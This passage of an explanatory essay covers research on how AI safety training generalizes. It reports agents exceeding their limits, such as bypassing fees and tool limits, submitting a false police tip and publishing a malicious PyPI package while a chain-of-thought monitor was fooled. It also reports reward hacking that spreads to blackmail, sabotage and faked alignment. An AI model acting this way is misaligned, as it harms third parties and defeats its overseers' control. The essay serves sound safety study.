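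With this method, the model retrieves the policy and computes how it applies. Suppose it recalls the right part of the policy for 95 percent of requests and applies it correctly in 90 percent of those cases. It then gets 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, of requests right by this route. If researchers put the policy back into the prompt, recall should no longer be a problem and the figure should rise to 90 percent. Comparing results with and without the policy in the prompt would show how many mistakes come from recall, much as TriviaQA separates remembering a fact from reading it in an article.

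Guan and colleagues reported that their models became better at refusing harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. Changing only the threshold for refusal would have improved one of these at the expense of the other. They also found that a model trained on safety examples only in English refused about as well in other languages as one whose safety examples included those languages. So the model was not just matching English words. But it might still have compared the meaning of requests with that of stored examples, which would also work in any language it understands.

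Later work has tried to reproduce the method outside OpenAI. *STAR-1* (2025) points out that earlier studies had not supplied concrete policies or data for others to use. It provides a policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for responding, and uses about a thousand training examples. Each request goes into one or more categories, which determine the policies that apply. For instance, a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details falls under privacy and personal data. Putting a request in the wrong category could lead to a bad answer even if the model has memorised every policy.

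*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines models that learn this reasoning from another model. Larger teacher models gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, so the quality of the training data depends on the teacher. The paper traces unsafe behaviour in the trained models back to the base model, as it was before this training. This is similar to what Kutasov and colleagues say about models falling back on ordinary text, and it suggests that a model can learn a policy and still keep older habits.

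### Reasons and examples

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on examples that also give the reasons for it. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't use those means. For a second version, they generated the transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then removed the instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both versions, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations.

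They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on each kind of data, then measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over tests that involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
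| Advice to people in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting because it consists only of chats in which a user has the dilemma and Claude recommends what to do, while the tests require the model to act for itself with tools. Chat training can therefore carry over to agents after all, and the content of the chats seems to matter more than their resemblance to the test.

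However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's published principles, the rate rose from about 1 to 19 percent. The rewriting may have improved the recommendations as well as the explanations.

The two approaches also differed on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training on scenarios like those in the tests reduced bad behaviour in the tests but not in the audits, as expected if the model had stored cases. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of the audits.

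The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. (The effects of training on narrow examples of bad behaviour can spread in the same way.) The models might only have learned to recite the principles, so the researchers compared recall with behaviour. The models that recalled the principles best also behaved best, but more training on the documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

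Other findings in the same work suggest that a model can know a policy without fully adopting it. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the principles without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

A small experiment from Anthropic better isolates the effect of reasons. Researchers first trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences by different values. Someone who always buys local cheese, for example, might be patriotic or might want to save money. They then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of the preferences. Each model showed the value from its own documents in new areas, including art and transport. Because the examples were identical, the difference must have come from the explanations.

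The researchers also tried the method on scenarios in which a model acts as an agent and could do harm. According to the news site The Decoder, models without this training often justified harmful actions by appealing to urgency or self-preservation, or by playing down the consequences. Training on documents that explained the values behind the rules generalised better than training on lists of rules. The documents had to present each behaviour as a consequence of a value, and it was not enough for the two to appear together in the training data.

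Anthropic has adopted this approach in the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains its reasoning so that Claude could work out the rules for itself and act well in situations the rules don't anticipate. The constitution still includes a few *hard constraints*, which are things Claude should never do.

### Working around restrictions on real websites

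Agents have also ignored limits outside fictional scenarios. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

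The best-known case involved a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a murder. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

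Missing training cases seem a good explanation for the false tip. A current model would almost certainly say no if asked in a chat whether to send the police false information about a murder. Here, nobody asked that question. The task was to do something typical on the page, the page contained a form, and filling in a form is typical. A model that had learned to recognise harmful requests would not have found one here, because the harm came from an ordinary action in an unusual place.

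The other cases fit this explanation less well. An agent that works around a fee or a limit on its own tools has encountered the restriction and treated it as an obstacle. It may have reasoned badly about whether the restriction applied to it, or given too much weight to finishing the task. Training that rewards agents for completing tasks could produce that habit without any further motive. Anthropic's investigation of four more serious incidents, published in September, found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Those were different incidents, but the findings make a hidden motive less likely here too.

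Researchers could tell the explanations apart by rerunning such cases with small changes, such as adding a single reminder that the website is real. If the reminder stops the agent, the agent probably had not recognised what kind of situation it was in. If the agent goes ahead anyway, a shortage of examples is a poor explanation.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one had large effects in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real use. These results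 look more like a policy that depends on a judgement about the task than a fixed reaction to a warning. So a model with a sound policy can still act badly when it misjudges what it is doing.

### Can a model reason its way out of a rule?

One advantage of a fixed refusal over a reasoned one is that it doesn't depend on an argument. A model that reasons about how a policy applies can also find reasons to make an exception. In the blackmail scenario, one model called blackmail "an ethical gray area", then decided that its main goal of serving American interests justified it. Claude Fable 5 gave a justification for fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

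The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's September investigation of what its models did during cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

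Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief explained its behaviour, the investigators restarted the model from various points with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that the original had received, one at a time. Without the original's earlier reasoning, these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

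Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it did so less often in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*. The reasoning may have caused the attack, or it may have justified a decision the model had already made, as when models defended planted answers at length. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Which explanation is right matters little for the objection, because the written reasoning did not prevent the attack in either case.

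Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought afterwards to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. It would have missed this incident, because Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

Claude Opus 4.7, another model in the investigation, made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This is how a model applying a policy should behave, since its mistake came from a missing fact and became less common when the investigators supplied that fact.

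Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another such incident, in a similar exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the PyPI incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a seriously harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models always said first that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do to a real target. Anthropic also found that adding more safety exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so the fault may lie more in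 how models learn to reason than in reasoning itself.

The classifiers that screen Fable 5 for cyberattacks are a simpler safeguard, and they would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. They give a fixed response that can't be argued with, but they also can't make an exception for a legitimate attack on a practice system. This is presumably why evaluators normally switch such classifiers off for these exercises.

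A hard constraint inside the model would avoid that problem only if the model could tell when the constraint applied. Mythos 5 kept classifying real systems as simulated, so it could have applied a rule against attacking real systems and still published the package. A rule against publishing malicious code outside the practice machine would not have depended on that classification.

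## Why do some narrowly trained behaviours spread widely?

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that had security flaws, with no warning to the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious, including some that called for enslaving humans. The original model gave almost no malicious answers.

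A model that had only stored these cases, or had learned a general rule for writing insecure code, would write flawed code for similar requests and otherwise stay the same. Researchers call the wider change *emergent misalignment*, where misaligned means acting against what developers and users want.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational purpose had the effect. The answers in the educational set were just as flawed, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. It must also matter whether the user wanted them.

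Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on bad advice in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on good advice did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it required three quarters of the examples to be bad.

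*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in four open models. After training on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good answers. Newer models also show the effect, but to varying degrees. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports it in Qwen3.5-27B, while bad medical advice made only 4.5 percent of OLMo 3.1's answers misaligned.

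### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Developers don't normally train models on harmful advice, but they can reward bad behaviour by accident. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by altering the tests a program has to pass. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in coding exercises also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims.

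When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the other misconduct. This method is called *inoculation prompting*.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B and published their training environment. It contained 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They were also more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change, and neither did models whose training prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. However, an earlier replication by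 Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving permission to cheat.

The spread isn't always so broad. Wang and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of its programming tasks. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it was more likely than a non-cheating version to remove safety checks and to claim results from tools it didn't have.

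Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model permission to reward hack before it learned to do so. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. Yet when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average misalignment in separate runs was 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, in this case between cheating and bad character. The stories and principles that improved Claude's behaviour may have been more effective because they agreed with what the model had already learned about good conduct.

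Cheating can spread even without any change to a model's weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record. The agents could not have copied the earlier answer, so they must have picked up something more general from it.

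### Why not learn only the narrow behaviour?

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both solutions fit the training data, because it covers only medicine. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why models tend to learn the general solution.

They first had to show that a narrow solution was possible. To find one, they penalised the model for changing its answers on other subjects. The penalty used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A common form is

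KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the new model's probability for each answer and q is the original model's. If the original gives a sound answer to a question about money 99 percent of the time and a harmful one 1 percent of the time, and the new model gives them 80 and 20 percent of the time, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.01), or 0.43. A model that has changed only its medical advice pays nothing.

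With this penalty, the model learned to give bad advice about medicine and little else. But the general solution reached a lower training loss for a change of the same size, and random disturbances damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the general one.

Other attempts to keep learning narrow support the same conclusion. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven methods. Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data was not enough, while a KL penalty did better than more elaborate methods. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule of a model trained on risky financial advice. None of the schedules gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar training loss. This result is weaker evidence, because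 changing the schedule does not specifically favour narrow learning.

The result resembles the efficiency account of grokking, in which training favours the circuit that fits the data with the smallest weights. In both cases, the training data doesn't determine what the model should do on other inputs, and the solution that needs smaller weights happens to apply more widely.

The parallel with grokking has limits, though. In grokking, the alternative to the rule is a lookup, which has to store more with every example. The narrow solution here is already a rule, since it produces bad answers to medical questions the model has never seen. Another thousand medical examples would not require it to store more, so there is no reason to expect a critical dataset size above which the general solution replaces it. Grokking also involves a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising,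 whereas Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell.

The efficiency account of grokking is disputed, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites networks that grokked while their weight norm was increasing. The account also doesn't explain why general harmfulness would be an efficient solution for a language model. The reason may be that its pretraining data included a great deal of text about villains.

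### A character the model already knew

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because a model imitating that character is more likely to give the bad advice. The model then also shows the character's other habits.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model divides its belief about whose answers it is producing among three characters. A helpful assistant writes flawed code without warning 1 percent of the time, and each of the others does so 50 percent of the time. Each flawed example multiplies a character's share by its chance of producing that example, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100 percent:

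| Character | At the start | After 2 examples | After 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99.9% | 28% | 0.02% |
| Malicious in general | 0.1% | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful only in code | 0.001% | 0.7% | 1% |

More flawed code cannot change the relative likelihood of the last two characters, because both are equally likely to write it. The malicious character remains a hundred times more likely only because it started that way. The persona and efficiency explanations are therefore compatible. Strengthening a character that is already familiar from pretraining may take only a small change, while a character that is harmful only in code would have to be built.

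The calculation also accounts for the comparison in which the user asks for flawed code to use in a class. A helpful assistant would provide that code just as a malicious one would, so the example is no evidence of malice. Permission to cheat could likewise stop an example of cheating from being evidence of malice.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o by comparing its internal features before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models trained with rewards for bad answers.

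Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models they studied. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one of them produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, more than any of their harmful training sets did. Features chosen at random almost never had this effect. The web documents that most strongly activated the important features were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same material did.

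*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar difference without any fine-tuning. When the prompt presented harmful financial or sports advice as the model's earlier answers and the model continued from them, 32 to 34 percent of its new answers were misaligned. When the prompt presented the same content as documents, about 1 percent were. Harmful content evidently has much more effect when it is presented as the assistant's own behaviour.

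Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes the model forget its safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, since fine-tuned models behaved badly on slightly overlapping sets of questions with the model before safety training. But Wang and colleagues got just as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Forgetting also doesn't explain why training on good answers left behaviour intact.

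Li and colleagues make a stronger objection to the persona account. If fine-tuning switched the model to a generally evil character, the model should behave badly on every subject. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning data, then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Answers became less evil as the distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead instructed models to act evil, how evil the answers were had no consistent relationship with distance.

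Forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the layer that gave the best result. Still, the gradual decline looks like the result of a heuristic with a very wide range, since it fits neither a store of cases nor a policy that applies everywhere.

Models that become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning may not all share one kind of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues had found similar directions of misalignment in separately fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues found this similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice, but not between either of those and models trained on insecure code. When they removed a code-trained model's direction from the medical model, misalignment rose from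 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 percent. There may be several malicious personas, or "persona" may be a loose description of changes that depend on the training data.

The spread also seems easier to undo than the original habit. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on good health advice, and within 35 steps only 0.5 percent of its answers were misaligned. But it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model they had retrained on secure code.

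### Behaviour that stays tied to a trigger

Some learned behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models were trained with an extra sentence in the prompt encouraging them to cheat. They cheated nearly every time the sentence was there and almost never when it was missing. This resembles a lookup with the sentence as the key, except that it retrieves a way of behaving that works on new problems, rather than a single answer as in a table of sums.

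Inoculation prompting works by tying the bad behaviour to a prompt that won't be present in ordinary use, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model trained entirely on cheating solutions later cheated less and solved more problems correctly if its training prompt had asked for the cheating. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

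The behaviour is still there, though, and a user may be able to bring it back. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned three recent open models on harmful advice with a version of this method. Where the test was informative, typing the training instruction made 12 to 32 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which sentences of a similar form had this effect even when they meant the opposite, so the effect evidently depends partly on wording. A safety test that omits the cue would not detect the problem.

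### The right skill and the wrong goal

A behaviour can also spread harmfully even when every training example is good. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

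This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Get the coin" and "go to the far right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the agent's score didn't show which one it had learned. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common, because the two goals then earned different rewards.

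The agent computed its moves well in levels it had never seen, so memorisation doesn't explain its mistake. Wide generalization is therefore not safe in itself, because the rule that generalizes may be the wrong one. It can also make a failure worse, because this agent competently pursues something its designers didn't want, while one that had memorised its levels would get stuck in a new one.

### Could anyone have predicted the cheating rates?

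Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, tests agents on ordinary tasks where a shortcut is available:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
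| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

The developer's name is a poor predictor, since Google's models range from 8 to 63 percent. Capability may not help much either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. The institute concludes that training details have a large influence. By contrast, introducing a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, Qureshi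 warns that stronger models are more vulnerable to it. The two claims concern different behaviours, so both could be true.

In a controlled experiment, we can predict a model's behaviour from its training. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that a model will cheat if its training rewards cheating, and that other misconduct will follow unless the training prompt permitted the cheating. To make such predictions for commercial models, we would need to know how many training tasks had exploitable flaws, how often the model found them, what its prompts allowed and whether later training penalised cheating, but companies publish little of this. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. We could not predict a low cheating rate from that alone, because the method is better at preventing cheating from leading to other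 misconduct than at stopping the model from learning to cheat.

For the same reason, a model's cheating rate is an uncertain guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model is also a concern when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's experiments support this for models that learned to cheat without permission. But two models with the same cheating rate could behave very differently on other tasks if only one had learned that cheating was allowed.

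Li and colleagues' distance measure might help forecast which situations are most at risk, but it requires both the training data and the test prompts. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, and most developers keep their training data private, so neither Gray Swan nor those developers could make that forecast alone.
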